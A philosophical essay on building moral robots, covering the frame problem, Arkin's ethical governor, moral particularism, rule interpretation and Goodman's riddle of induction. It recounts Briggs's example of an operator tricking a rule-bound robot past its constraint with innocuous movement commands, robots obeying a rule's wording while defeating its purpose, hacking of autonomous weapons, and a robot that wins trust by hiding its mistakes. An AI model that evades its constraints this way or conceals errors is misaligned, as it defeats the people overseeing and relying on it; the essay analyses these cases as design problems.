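That claim is too strong for some duties. A robot obeying a rule against lying only has to compare what it is about to say with what it believes. A robot obeying a rule against entering bedrooms needs to know where it is and whether it has permission. A duty to prevent harm requires a wider search, because almost anything in a building can hurt somebody. Lin and colleagues themselves point out that a robot bound by Asimov's law might have to intervene constantly to protect people from small risks, such as working near an X-ray machine. How much a robot has to search depends more on what its duties are about than on whether its designer prefers Kantian or utilitarian ethics.

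They also concede that people choose what to do by rough evaluations, and that a robot might manage with the same if it only needs to do as well as people do. Their claim of impossibility therefore applies only to a perfect moral reasoner. They favor a hybrid design and would allow the robot only into situations where it can function properly.

### A robot that obeys "go straight"

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), describes a thought experiment about the simplest possible case, a robot with one rule and one thing to protect. The robot, M1, is in a room with several towers of soda cans, each a different color. It knows who owns each tower, and its only moral rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is not there, and the operator owns the rest.

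When the operator says "knock down the red tower", M1 correctly refuses. The operator then uses simple movement commands to steer M1 until it faces the tower, and says "go straight". M1 drives into the tower and knocks it down, because it checks the rule against a description of what it is about to do, and "go straight" doesn't mention a tower. M1 makes no error in its moral reasoning, since the rule is trivial to apply.

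The obvious repair is to add that going straight destroys any tower directly in front of the robot. That covers this case, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighboring tower might topple into it. The programmer's task grows as the robot acquires new abilities, such as moving towers, repainting them or throwing things. Repainting would be particularly awkward for M1, because it uses a tower's color to identify the owner. An operator could have it paint the red tower green and then order it to knock down the green one.

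Briggs imagines an operator who looks for any gap between what the robot's actions can physically cause and what the robot can infer about them. Even if the programmer closed every gap, the robot would have too much to compute. Just four movement commands can form over a million different sequences of ten. A robot that checked every way its operator might be tricking it would be as paralyzed as R1D1. Briggs suggests that the robot could check less when it trusts the operator more, which amounts to a rule for when to stop thinking. The robot then has to work out whom to trust, and Briggs also describes operators who get around this safeguard by lying.

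The example shows how difficult prediction is, but it makes relevance look easier than it is. The only fact that matters in M1's world is whether the red tower is still standing, so M1 does not need to survey every consequence of "go straight". It could simulate the physics of each command and check only the red tower. It would make mistakes when the simulation was wrong, but it would not deliberate endlessly like R2D1. The care robot can use this method only in part. It can simulate whether the door will hit someone, but there is no single object in the room it could check to see whether an action respects the resident's privacy or dignity.

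Briggs concludes that machine ethics inherits the long-standing general problems of AI, and that nothing in principle prevents researchers from solving them. The soda-can case supports this modest conclusion because it shows that a correct moral rule alone does not make a robot safe, but gives no reason to think the remaining problems are impossible to solve.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The most detailed plans for a robot with moral constraints come from military research. The roboticist Ronald Arkin set out a design in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Schieman (2022) recounts in *LAWS and the Law* that Arkin starts from the fact that human soldiers often break the laws of war. He cites a US Army survey of soldiers back from Iraq in which some expressed tolerance of abuse and torture. Arkin thinks a robot could do better than soldiers without being perfect,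 because it would not be afraid, angry or vengeful.

The central component is what he calls an ethical governor. It works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's control system issues a command to use lethal force, which goes to the governor before the robot fires.
2. Other parts of the system supply evidence about civilians, likely damage to surrounding buildings and whether the attack would be proportionate.
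3. The governor compares this evidence with constraints taken from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for the mission.
4. If every condition holds, the robot attacks. A constraint can halt the process at any point.

Arkin added two safeguards in case the governor made mistakes. The first, a "responsibility adviser", lets a human operator override the governor after entering credentials that identify them for a later review. The second, which Arkin calls "guilt", is a counter that goes up when the robot learns it has acted unethically. The higher the count, the more cautiously the robot behaves. Briggs sees this as an easy substitute for finding out what went wrong. The drawback is that a care robot which had once hit someone with a door would become more reluctant to open any door, including one with an injured woman behind it.

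Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that the governor works only if somebody has already solved the frame problem. He uses one of Arkin's own examples, in which an unmanned aircraft has identified an enemy convoy inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. A hospital is close by to the west, an apartment building is to the north and a single taxi is to the south. The governor weighs the evidence and finds that it satisfies the constraint "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

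Klincewicz objects that Arkin does not explain how the aircraft "encounters", "discriminates", "assesses" and "determines". By the time the governor receives its evidence, something has already picked out the hospital, the apartments and the taxi from everything else in view and labeled them correctly. Klincewicz treats the labeling as a further problem, the problem of representation. If the weapon cannot find the relevant consequences, he says, it will either act rashly like R1 or sit idle like Dennett's other two robots. Arkin himself thought robots were unlikely to be able to judge military necessity or tell targets apart reliably in the near future.

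A defender of Arkin could accept the idle weapon. If the governor holds fire whenever evidence is missing, its failures will mostly mean lost military advantage, and an army might accept that to avoid killing civilians. But holding fire helps only with dangers that the constraints cover. If no constraint mentions dams, and the convoy is parked on one above a village, every listed condition may hold and the robot will attack. So Klincewicz is right that the governor depends on a solution to the relevance problem, or at least a good approximation. The problem is worse for the care robot, which has no equivalent of holding fire, because the woman may die if it waits in the corridor.

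Klincewicz does not claim that the problem is insoluble. He assumes that engineers will solve it, at least approximately, and asks what follows:

- No simple algorithm will do the job, so the software will be enormously complex.
- More complex software tends to have more bugs.
- Hackers can exploit bugs to take control of a machine.
- A hijacked weapon could do more harm than the crimes of human soldiers that it was meant to prevent.

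Klincewicz concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons even if they can build them. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive calls for autonomous weapons that are robust against unintended attacks and resistant to tampering. He thinks meeting the first demand makes the second very hard or impossible to meet.

The strength of this argument depends on risks that nobody has measured. Klincewicz cites militants in Iraq who intercepted video from American Predator drones, but those drones had no ethical governor, so the case shows that simpler weapons are vulnerable as well. He does not estimate how much danger the extra complexity adds. He acknowledges in one note that he assumes hacked weapons would be worse than lawless soldiers, and in another that he has not explicitly considered solutions based on machine learning, which has since become the main alternative to written rules.

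He considers cutting the weapon off from all communication so that nobody could hijack it. He thinks this would confine it to stable, predictable places such as open desert or sea, and that no human would be able to intervene. A care home would face a similar choice. A connected robot can call a nurse, but an intruder who took control of it could open every bedroom in the building.

### When one rule depends on the others

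A robot may have to find relevant rules as well as relevant facts, and some rules make this harder than others. Schieman compares very concrete rules with very abstract ones. "If the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and put it in" is very concrete, and anyone following it needs to look only at the dishwasher and the dish. "Always treat people with respect" covers a huge number of cases without describing any of them. The more abstract the rule, the less its wording helps a robot decide where to look.

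Many of the laws of war lie between these two. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths. This law could be very restrictive or demand little, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman points out that people interpret such words using social norms, which differ between communities.

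The largest difficulty he raises is what he calls the global reasoning problem. To apply a law, people usually have to reconcile it with other laws, past cases and changing interpretations. Article 23(b) of the 1907 Hague Regulations, for instance, prohibits killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". It does not mention assassination, but lawyers generally read it as banning assassination in wartime, and a 1956 US Army field manual says so. A robot given only the article's text would not learn that it covers assassination.

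That example is less troublesome than it looks. Once lawyers have agreed on the interpretation, a programmer can add it as another rule, just as Wright added self-defence to the law of murder. If the interpretation changed again, somebody could update the program. Schieman's second example is harder to handle this way.

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In several counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement allowed soldiers to attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be carrying wounded people to treatment. The legal justification was that unmarked vehicles do not have protected status. The military justification was that fighters often used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a battle. But the convention exists to help the wounded, and Schieman observes that the moral reason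 for the protection seems to apply to an unmarked vehicle carrying them.

If a robot checks only for the red cross, the patient in the back is irrelevant, but if it considers why the protection exists, the patient may be the most important fact. So what counts as relevant depends on how the robot interprets the purpose of the rule and balances it against the purposes behind the rules of engagement. The same problem arises for the care robot when the home's manual forbids entry without permission. If the rule is meant to protect residents' privacy, an unconscious woman's state of undress is a reason to send for a nurse instead of going in, but if it is meant to give residents control over their own rooms, what she said last month about emergencies matters more.

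Schieman considers the objection that commanders need only a weapon that behaves as the law requires, and should not care whether it consults the law. He has some sympathy for this view, but worries that a machine that learned its behaviour from examples might have learned to avoid attacking civilians other things being equal, whereas the law forbids attacking them intentionally in any circumstances. The two rules give the same answer in most cases, so observers might not discover the difference until other things were not equal.

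As Schieman says, none of this makes legal compliance impossible for a machine. Humans have the abilities that the law demands, and he leaves it to research to find out whether machines can acquire them. Commanders also do some of the weighing before any soldier meets a suspicious van, by issuing rules of engagement that balance military and humanitarian aims. A care home can do the same with a manual and individual care plans. Such guidance would be enough only if its writers could anticipate how the purposes of different rules will compare in cases they have not seen, and some philosophers deny that anyone can put that much of morality into rules.

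## Whether morality can be written as rules

A care home's manual can settle a conflict in advance only if its writers can describe the conflict and the right answer in general terms. Moral particularists doubt that anyone can do this for morality as a whole. Their opponents, the generalists, think principles are central to morality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes two roles for moral principles. A standard explains why acts are right or wrong, while a guide helps someone decide what to do. For example, "buy low and sell high" is a standard for success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is a more useful guide for an investor. Much of the dispute over moral principles concerns standards, whereas a robot mainly needs guides. Even if no set of principles explains every right act, a few could still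 help a robot avoid most wrong acts.

### From the frame problem to morality

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons base a case for particularism on the frame problem in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as computation, in which the mind manipulates representations by rules that a programmer could write down.
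2. This approach has never got past the frame problem.
3. People do find what is relevant, so human thinking probably works in some other way.
4. People can therefore master morality even if no exceptionless principles capture it.
5. This favors the view that exceptionless principles do not fully capture morality.

They write only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for this conclusion, so they offer support for it rather than proof.

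Step 3 is open to doubt, because designs such as the global workspace suggest that a computer could judge relevance well enough. But the argument doesn't need step 3. A global workspace, in which specialist processes trigger one another, needs no exceptionless rule for which facts matter, so step 4 could be true even if the brain is a computer.

Everyday experience seems to fit step 4. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, describes promising his wife to meet her for dinner. He simply sees this as something to be done, without thinking to check whether he made the promise under coercion. A generalist can reply that people follow rules without noticing, as when speakers just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. Tsu answers that unconscious rules would not help. A reliable rule about promises would have to include all its exceptions, and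 the mind would have to check each one, which raises the frame problem again.

That is a good objection to a mind that works through a list. It is weaker against default rules, although an exact default reasoner may still have to search everything it accepts to check that nothing blocks a rule. A reasoner that acts on the default until it notices an exception avoids this search but sometimes misses an exception.

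Step 5 is the weakest because it infers what morality is from how minds work. Väyrynen (2006) points out in *Moral Generalism* that moral facts might depend on principles even if some people were bad at thinking in terms of them. Similarly, a child can catch a ball without knowing any mechanics, even though the ball follows Newton's laws. Horgan and Timmons can still fairly claim to have removed one reason for believing in exceptionless principles, namely that nobody could master morality without them.

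Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge rely on a reason of this kind in their 2006 book *Principled Ethics*. They start from the existence of wise people, who judge reliably even in new situations. In Tsu's summary, they argue that wise people have limited minds, so they could not be reliable if the features that might matter were infinite or too numerous to manage. They conclude that the number of such features must be manageable and that rules can specify them.

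Tsu replies that almost anything can matter morally. If you promise your girlfriend to wear yellow shoelaces on a date, their color becomes morally relevant. This is a weak objection to rules, because the rule about keeping promises already explains why the shoelaces matter. A short list of rules can make endlessly many features relevant, much as a finite grammar generates endlessly many sentences. Tsu's comparison with an art critic is a better reply. Countless features could affect the quality of a painting, but a critic only has to notice the ones in the painting she is looking at. Similarly, a wise person might respond to the relevant features of each situation without having a list of every feature that could matter.

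### When a reason changes sides

The most prominent argument for particularism rests on holism about reasons. Jonathan Dancy, particularism's main developer, holds that a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. This resembles Fodor's claim that anything may be relevant to anything else, but it concerns what counts for or against an act rather than how minds work.

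The fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from the library. At the bedroom door, the fact that the resident is alone might count for or against going in. It is a reason to go in if she has fallen, because nobody else is there to help, but a reason to stay out if she has sent everyone away so that she can cry in private.

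Holists distinguish a reason from the conditions that allow it to count as a reason. In an example that Väyrynen adapts from Dancy, a woman has promised to do something. Nobody tricked her into promising, she was sane at the time, and the promised act is not immoral. A holist regards the promise as her reason to act and the other facts as background conditions. Similarly, water and light make a plant grow. A severe frost would prevent growth, but the absence of frost is not part of what makes the plant grow.

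Atomists, who reject holism, can combine all these facts into one large reason that always counts the same way: she promised, while sane and without being tricked, to do something that was not immoral. But such large reasons may rarely occur twice, which makes it odd to think that people act on them.

Default logic can represent a reason that favors an act in one case and counts against it in another. A designer could write one default on which the resident's being alone favors going in, a second that excludes the first when she has asked for solitude, and a third on which her being alone then favors staying out. Because rules determine when the reason changes direction, Horty's theory of reasons as defaults lets generalists accept holism while keeping their principles. Kant arguably accepted something similar, since he seems to have held that a person's happiness counts in favor of an act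 only when it is consistent with the categorical imperative.

Dancy objects that if holism is true, any principles that happen to hold are "cosmic accidents". But a principle does not seem accidental if it states when and why a reason switches from counting for an action to counting against it. Holism implies only that being a reason does not prevent something from counting differently in some other possible case. An argument from holism to particularism must also show that nobody could list all the ways in which reasons change.

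Tsu tries to show this by writing out the rule about promises. Keeping a promise counts in favor of an act, unless someone coerced you into making it. But if someone coerced you into promising not to harm an innocent person, you still have a reason to keep your word. You have no reason to keep a promise to kill your friend's enemy or to strangle his neighbor's cat. A more abstract exception for immoral promises covers both of those cases, but not a promise from which the other person has released you, or a foolish one you made to yourself. Tsu concedes that the list of exceptions might be finite, but he objects that every other moral rule has its own list and that people could not manage them all. Failed attempts are weaker evidence than a proof, but Wright had the same experience when he wrote legal rules for a machine and had to keep a slot open for the next exception.

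Particularism also has an internal difficulty. Its defenders usually deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the overall verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that without such a formula, it is unclear what it means for a fact to "count in favour" of an act. Engineers face a version of this choice, because a robot that adds up the numerical weights of the norms it would break is using the kind of formula that particularists reject.

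### Principles with hedges

Several philosophers accept that moral principles have exceptions but try to keep the principles. Richard Holton adds the clause "that's it", so the principle about lying becomes "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong". The clause means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little claim instead that lying is wrong under normal or privileged conditions. Their version also allows for lying in a game of bluff, where the rule against lying serves no purpose even though no other principle outweighs it.

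In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), Väyrynen goes further and argues that a hedged principle can include an account of what would make an exception to it permissible, so someone can understand the principle without learning a list of exceptions. McKeever and Ridge think that knowing what to do in a particular case presupposes only default principles, and that exceptionless principles have a role in explaining how a wise person can cope with the full range of new cases.

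A hedged privacy rule for the care robot might forbid entering a room without permission unless staying out would defeat the rule's purpose, which is to give residents control over their own rooms. If water runs out from under a resident's door, the robot could enter even if nobody had written an exception for floods, because she would presumably want someone to come in. The hedge avoids an endless list of exceptions, but it requires the robot to have enough judgment to work out what the resident would want.

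Particularists disagree about whether to accept hedged principles. Tsu thinks they are harmless to his view, since he can accept "keep promises unless there is a good explanation for not doing so" as a rule of thumb. Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, counts hedged and defeasible principles among the moral generalizations that particularism opposes. A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a robot with a hedged rule needs the same judgment whichever side is right.

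### Who interprets the rule

Badea and Artus (2021) make an argument that would apply even if someone completed the list. In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, they take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work the claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A second rule can explain how to apply the first, but someone has to interpret the second rule too. As a result, a machine may interpret a rule in a way that its wording allows but its designers would never approve, which Badea and Artus call the interpretation problem.

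Badea and Artus's best example comes from American football. In the 1890s, teams used a tactic called the flying wedge, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The rules did not prohibit this. The sport banned it because it was dangerous and dull to watch, although the rules did not mention skill or flair. Badea and Artus think people may not have realized how much they valued those qualities until the wedge threatened them, in which case nobody could have written them into the rules beforehand.

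A care robot could also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. If told not to enter a bedroom without permission, it might stay in the corridor and slide a camera under the door. Or it might ask a sleeping woman whether it may come in and treat her silence as permission. Badea and Artus add that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world, which is why people don't worry about inventive chess programs.

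The argument that no rule can fix its own application is sometimes overstated. Once an engineer has turned "permission" into a line of code that checks for a signed form, the computer runs that line the same way every time, so it does not choose among interpretations. The code may still not do what the engineer wanted, and this gap is wider in machines that search for new ways to reach a goal. The argument also applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics, yet people can still add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particularism would on this view hold wherever we use concepts, and would no longer threaten traditional moral theory. The entry's example is that Kantians would have little reason to worry if the categorical imperative were no worse off than the basic rules of logic.

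Badea and Artus recommend building a moral machine around values such as honesty, ranking those values by importance, correcting the machine's behaviour over time, and giving it no more power than its reasoning can handle. They also suggest "relational" values such as being trusted, which the machine can measure by asking the people it works with. This helps because those people then do some of the interpreting. But a robot can also become trusted by hiding its mistakes, so "being trusted" needs interpretation as much as any rule does.

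### Rigid, loose or learned meanings

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan presents the problem of interpretation as a trilemma. A designer must decide what words like "harm" and "consent" mean to the machine, and Arvan argues that each of the three usual ways of doing so goes wrong.

Designers can give moral rules strict meanings. To be safe, they might read Kant's principle of respect for humanity as a ban on ever using physical force first, but then the machine could not drag somebody off an unsafe bridge. Arvan thinks adding exceptions does not help much, because people disagree about what the exceptions are.

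Designers can instead let the machine choose among several meanings, but it may then choose one that excuses something terrible, as people do. Arvan imagines a psychopath who watches an enemy drown and reasons that he did not kill the man but only failed to give help that nobody had a right to demand. The computer in the film *I, Robot* similarly decides that protecting humanity from harm means enslaving it.

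The last option is for the machine to learn meanings from human behaviour. Arvan expects it to learn our failings too, and to magnify them if it plans and predicts better than we do.

The word "permission" raises all three problems when the robot has to decide whether to enter a resident's bedroom. If permission means a signed form, the robot must ignore a resident who shouts "come in!" If the robot can choose the meaning, it may treat silence as permission. If it learns the meaning from the staff, it may copy carers who knock and enter without waiting for an answer.

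These dangers are real, but Arvan's evidence that designers cannot avoid them is weaker. Some of it comes from films, and much of the rest is disagreement among philosophers about what moral terms mean. A care home can ask each resident what should count as permission to enter her room, and use a strict meaning for cameras in the bathroom and a looser one for delivering tea, even if philosophers disagree about what consent means. Arvan also thinks there is a solution. He argues that people settle such meanings by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another, and that machines could learn to do the same, perhaps more reliably.

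### What each view recommends

A designer who agrees with McKeever and Ridge should keep writing rules. On their view, the exceptions form a manageable pattern, so new ones should become rarer as the designer adds rules. A care home could test this by recording how often staff overrule its robot because no rule covers the case. If the number had not fallen after several years, that would count against the approach, at least for the rules the home had chosen.

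A designer persuaded by Väyrynen would write fewer rules and state the purpose of each one. Most of the engineering would then go into the part of the robot that decides when a rule's purpose calls for an exception. The robot could still use Horty's logic to work out what follows from each decision and to record the reasons that were overridden.

A particularist would concentrate on training the robot's judgment. Dancy's entry "Moral Particularism" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes principles as "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need and that might even lead us into error. Not all particularists are so dismissive. Tsu accepts that rules summarizing past judgments are useful in emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate. This concession is important for a robot that hears a thud and may have to act immediately.

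Rules are also useful whoever is right about judgment. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that people need them to solve moral problems together. He discusses a school where Muslim parents want their daughter excused from activities that bring her physically close to boys, while the head teacher would let the girl decide. Clark thinks informed debate has to begin with each side stating its principles. Tsu replies that people can offer stories and particular considerations instead. Tsu may be right, but a resident who wants to know whether a robot will come into her room at night needs more than a story. Even a robot with excellent trained judgment should probably have a few rules that she can read and hold it to.

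### An incomplete list and a competent machine

Even if the particularists are right that no finite list of moral rules is complete, it does not follow that no machine can judge well. That conclusion also depends on assuming either that good judgment requires a complete list or that a machine can judge only by consulting one.

Nobody has a complete list, so the first assumption is false if people ever judge well. Horgan and Timmons's own argument depends on this, because they hold that people master morality without exceptionless principles. If people can do this, the lack of such principles cannot be what stops a machine.

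The other assumption fits the programs that Dennett and Dreyfus criticized, but not every machine. Tsu uses the philosopher Paul Churchland's account of the brain as a network of neurons to explain how people can recognize what matters without rules. Such a network groups cases by their similarity to typical examples, which Churchland calls prototypes, and the cases in a group need not share any one feature. Engineers build artificial networks that also sort cases by similarity. So although Tsu describes the frame problem as a problem for AI and not for us, his explanation of human judgment gives some reason to think that machines could acquire such judgment.

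A sceptic might answer that an artificial network is still a program, so if it always gave the right verdict, its finite set of instructions would amount to the rule for morality that particularists say nobody can write. But particularists would not count those instructions as a moral principle. Both sides generally agree that a principle has to explain why acts are right or wrong, and that a vast formula matching non-moral facts to verdicts does not qualify if it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. In any case, a care robot only has to do about as well as a good carer, whose brain is also finite and who sometimes makes mistakes.

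Particularism is therefore an argument against relying on a list, but it leaves open how well a trained machine would do. A robot trained on thousands of carers' decisions might respond to the thud sensibly or disastrously, depending on which cases it had seen and what it had learned from them.

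## Learning moral rules from cases: the problem of induction

Any finite set of carers' decisions fits many different rules, so what a robot learns from them depends on more than the decisions themselves. David Hume raised the general problem of induction in 1739. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, summarises Hume's thesis as the claim that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. The past success of such predictions does not solve the problem, because that success is itself a past regularity. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates this circularity with a joke about people who believe that the future will not resemble the past and defend the belief by saying that it has never worked before.

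Hume's problem applies to human learners as much as to machines, so it gives no special reason to distrust a robot. A later puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman causes more trouble for designers. Even if the future resembles the past, it can do so in many incompatible ways, and a learner has to pick one.

### Grue

In 1955 Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green before some future date, such as the start of 2030, or blue from that date on. Every emerald anyone has examined so far was green, and because it was examined before 2030, it was also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first predicts that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

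Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just for being an artificial word with a date in its definition. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue before 2030 and green afterwards. People who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", so they would think "green" was the word with a date in it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how Goodman's other attempts to exclude "grue" failed in the same way. He called words like "green" projectible, meaning that we can safely extend them to new cases, but it is hard to say what makes a word projectible.

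Scorzato argues that a real solution has to cover more than the example of grue. He identifies the projectible statements of science with the models that scientists regard as the state of the art. Ethics has no comparably accepted body of theory, so a designer cannot look up which moral words are projectible.

A moral version of grue is easy to make. Call an act "forlowed" if it is forbidden and happens before 2030, or is allowed and happens later. Suppose that carers have judged every uninvited entry on a quiet evening to be forbidden. Those entries all happened before 2030, so they were also forlowed. A robot that concludes that such entries are always forlowed will stay out until the end of 2029, and then start entering uninvited because it classes the entries as allowed.

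A designer can reject this rule because a date on its own doesn't change what is right. But a rule that forbids uninvited entry except when there is a sign of a fall has the same structure as "forlowed", and it is roughly the rule the designer wants. Moral exceptions often switch a verdict in this way, so the designer can't tell the robot to ignore every rule that switches. The robot has to know which switches are morally genuine, and it was meant to learn that from the cases.

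### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the robot records five yes-or-no features of each situation: whether it has permission, whether it suspects a fall, whether it is night, whether the resident has a visitor and whether a nurse is nearby. These give 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. A rule assigns "enter" or "stay out" to each one, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion.

The staff now label 20 different situations. A rule could assign either "enter" or "stay out" to each of the remaining 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules still fit all the labels. For any one of the 12, the robot would enter under exactly half of these rules and stay out under the other half, so the labels alone give no guidance about an unlabelled situation. With ten features instead of five, there would be 1,024 situations, and 20 labels would leave 2¹⁰⁰⁴ rules.

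A learner can only go further if it prefers some rules to others before it sees the data. Computer scientists call such a preference a bias, in a neutral sense of the word. Suppose the 20 labels are as follows:

- The staff mark all eight situations with neither permission nor a suspected fall as unacceptable.
- They mark 12 of the 16 situations with permission as acceptable.
- They label none of the eight situations in which the robot suspects a fall and has no permission.

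The designer allows only rules that list conditions and let the robot enter when all of them hold. Each feature can be required, excluded or ignored, so there are 3⁵ = 243 such rules. Only the rule "enter if you have permission" fits the labels. A rule that added another condition, such as daytime, would cover at most eight of the 12 acceptable situations. The bias has cut 4,096 rules to one, but a robot following that rule would leave an injured woman on the floor. The designer's choice of format determined this result, although the staff never said the robot should leave her there.

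If the designer instead allows rules that let the robot enter when any one of the listed conditions holds, two rules fit: "permission", and "permission or a suspected fall". They disagree only about the eight situations that nobody labelled. A learner that prefers shorter rules would then choose "permission" and again get the fall wrong.

### Why prefer simple rules?

*Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as the cornerstone assumption of learning theory. One mathematical argument for it is that few rules are short, so a short rule is unlikely to fit many labelled cases by luck. But this argument assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A rule learned on quiet evenings can have a guaranteed low error rate on such evenings and still be wrong about every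 fall.

Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, as Goodman pointed out. If the care home had a single word for "permission or a suspected fall", the better rule would be as short as the worse one. Aaronson replies that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should not be surprised when our predictions fail. That is a reasonable answer for emeralds, because anyone can look at one in 2030. But a robot's moral mistakes are discovered only if somebody notices and objects, and a resident who cannot speak may never do so.

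The data can also hide mistakes. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* gives the example of police who use arrest records to predict crime and decide where to send officers. Officers make arrests where they patrol, so the records partly reflect where police were sent in the past. A care home that trained its robot on residents' complaints would have a similar problem, since the residents least able to complain would seem the most content.

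The bias of a deep neural network is much harder to inspect than the bias in the five-feature example, which anyone can read and dispute. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* connects Goodman's riddle with the discovery that such networks rely partly on features that people find incomprehensible. A network might therefore classify the care home's records correctly by using something like "grue", a pattern its designers have no word for.

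### Fridgeons and the frame problem

Goodman's riddle also affects the law of inertia. People usually defend this assumption by observing that most things stay the same when somebody acts. Fodor objected by inventing his own property. He called a particle a "fridgeon" if and only if his fridge is running. Switching off the fridge is a trivial act, but it changes an astronomical number of facts because every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon.

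According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logic can represent the effect on fridgeons concisely, but the problem is justifying the law of inertia, because "most things stay the same" is true only if you count the right properties. Goodman had shown that induction also depends on choosing the right properties.

The care robot cannot exclude fridgeon-like properties by their form. When it opens one bedroom door, every other resident starts living in a home with an open bedroom door, which hardly matters. But if it enters a bedroom uninvited, every other resident starts living in a home where the robot does that. This property has the same form, because it depends on an event in somebody else's room, yet the residents might care about it very much.

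In 1991 the philosopher James Fetzer went further than Fodor and called the frame problem an instance of the problem of induction, because both are problems of "justifying some inferences about the future as opposed to others". Patrick Hayes, who had named the frame problem with McCarthy, disputed this the same year, and the encyclopedia describes Fetzer's view as highly controversial.

Fetzer's claim seems right about one part of the problem. Whether a robot should trust that a door will stay shut depends on evidence about how doors have behaved. But a designer who knew for certain what every action does, and so needed no further justification for inferences about the future, would still need a compact way to state what each action leaves unchanged. Finding one is the technical frame problem. The relevance problem would also remain, as Dennett argued with his example of a robot that knows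 every probability but cannot find the one about the bomb.

### Four training cases

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that learned a moral rule from examples. It deals with one dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health-care worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has duties to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. An expert scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from −2 to +2.

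Each case comes down to three facts: whether the treatment would prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm; whether it would improve the patient's life not at all, somewhat or significantly; and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from pressures such as lack of money, pain or irrational fear. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four:

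1. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept this.
2. A patient with a virus refuses medicine that could only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumors about it. The worker should accept this too.
3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
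4. A patient refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and his doctor thinks the refusal comes from depression. The doctor should try again.

The program used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical clauses that cover all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It learned that the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or a large loss of benefit. This principle gives an answer in all 18 cases.

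Four cases are labeled and 14 are not, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit the training data. MedEthEx narrowed these to one in two steps. The first relies on what Anderson and colleagues call a commonsense inference, that if an action is right in one case, it is also right in any case where every duty favors it at least as strongly. The worker should accept the religious patient's refusal even though his life is at stake, and so should also accept the other eight fully autonomous refusals. The table shows what settled each of the nine cases in which the refusal is not fully autonomous.

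| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | accept (inference) | accept (training) | try again (training) |
| Some harm | try again (bias) | try again (training) | try again (inference) |
| Severe harm | try again (bias) | try again (inference) | try again (inference) |

The commonsense inference settles 12 of the 14 open cases. The other two depend on the program's bias toward rules that place conditions on as few duties as possible. From the cancer case, the program learned a clause that requires some harm and puts no condition on benefit, so it also covers patients who would lose no benefit.

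Anderson and colleagues took the result as support for Ross's view that the duty to avoid harm weighs more than the duty to do good. The learned principle does treat the two differently, since some harm is enough for the worker to try again and some lost benefit is not. But the training cases do not show this difference, because a rule that weighs harm and lost benefit equally also fits all four. If each is scored from 0 to 2, the rule is that the worker should try again when the refusal is not fully autonomous and the two scores add up to at least 2. This rule differs from the learned principle only when there is some harm and no lost benefit, and there the program's answer came from its bias.

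Ethicists may well agree with that answer. Under the method, designers test a learned principle on further cases and refine it where it fails. This is in line with John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people go back and forth between principles and judgments about cases. If ethicists approved the answer, the support for Ross would come from their judgment, not from the four training cases.

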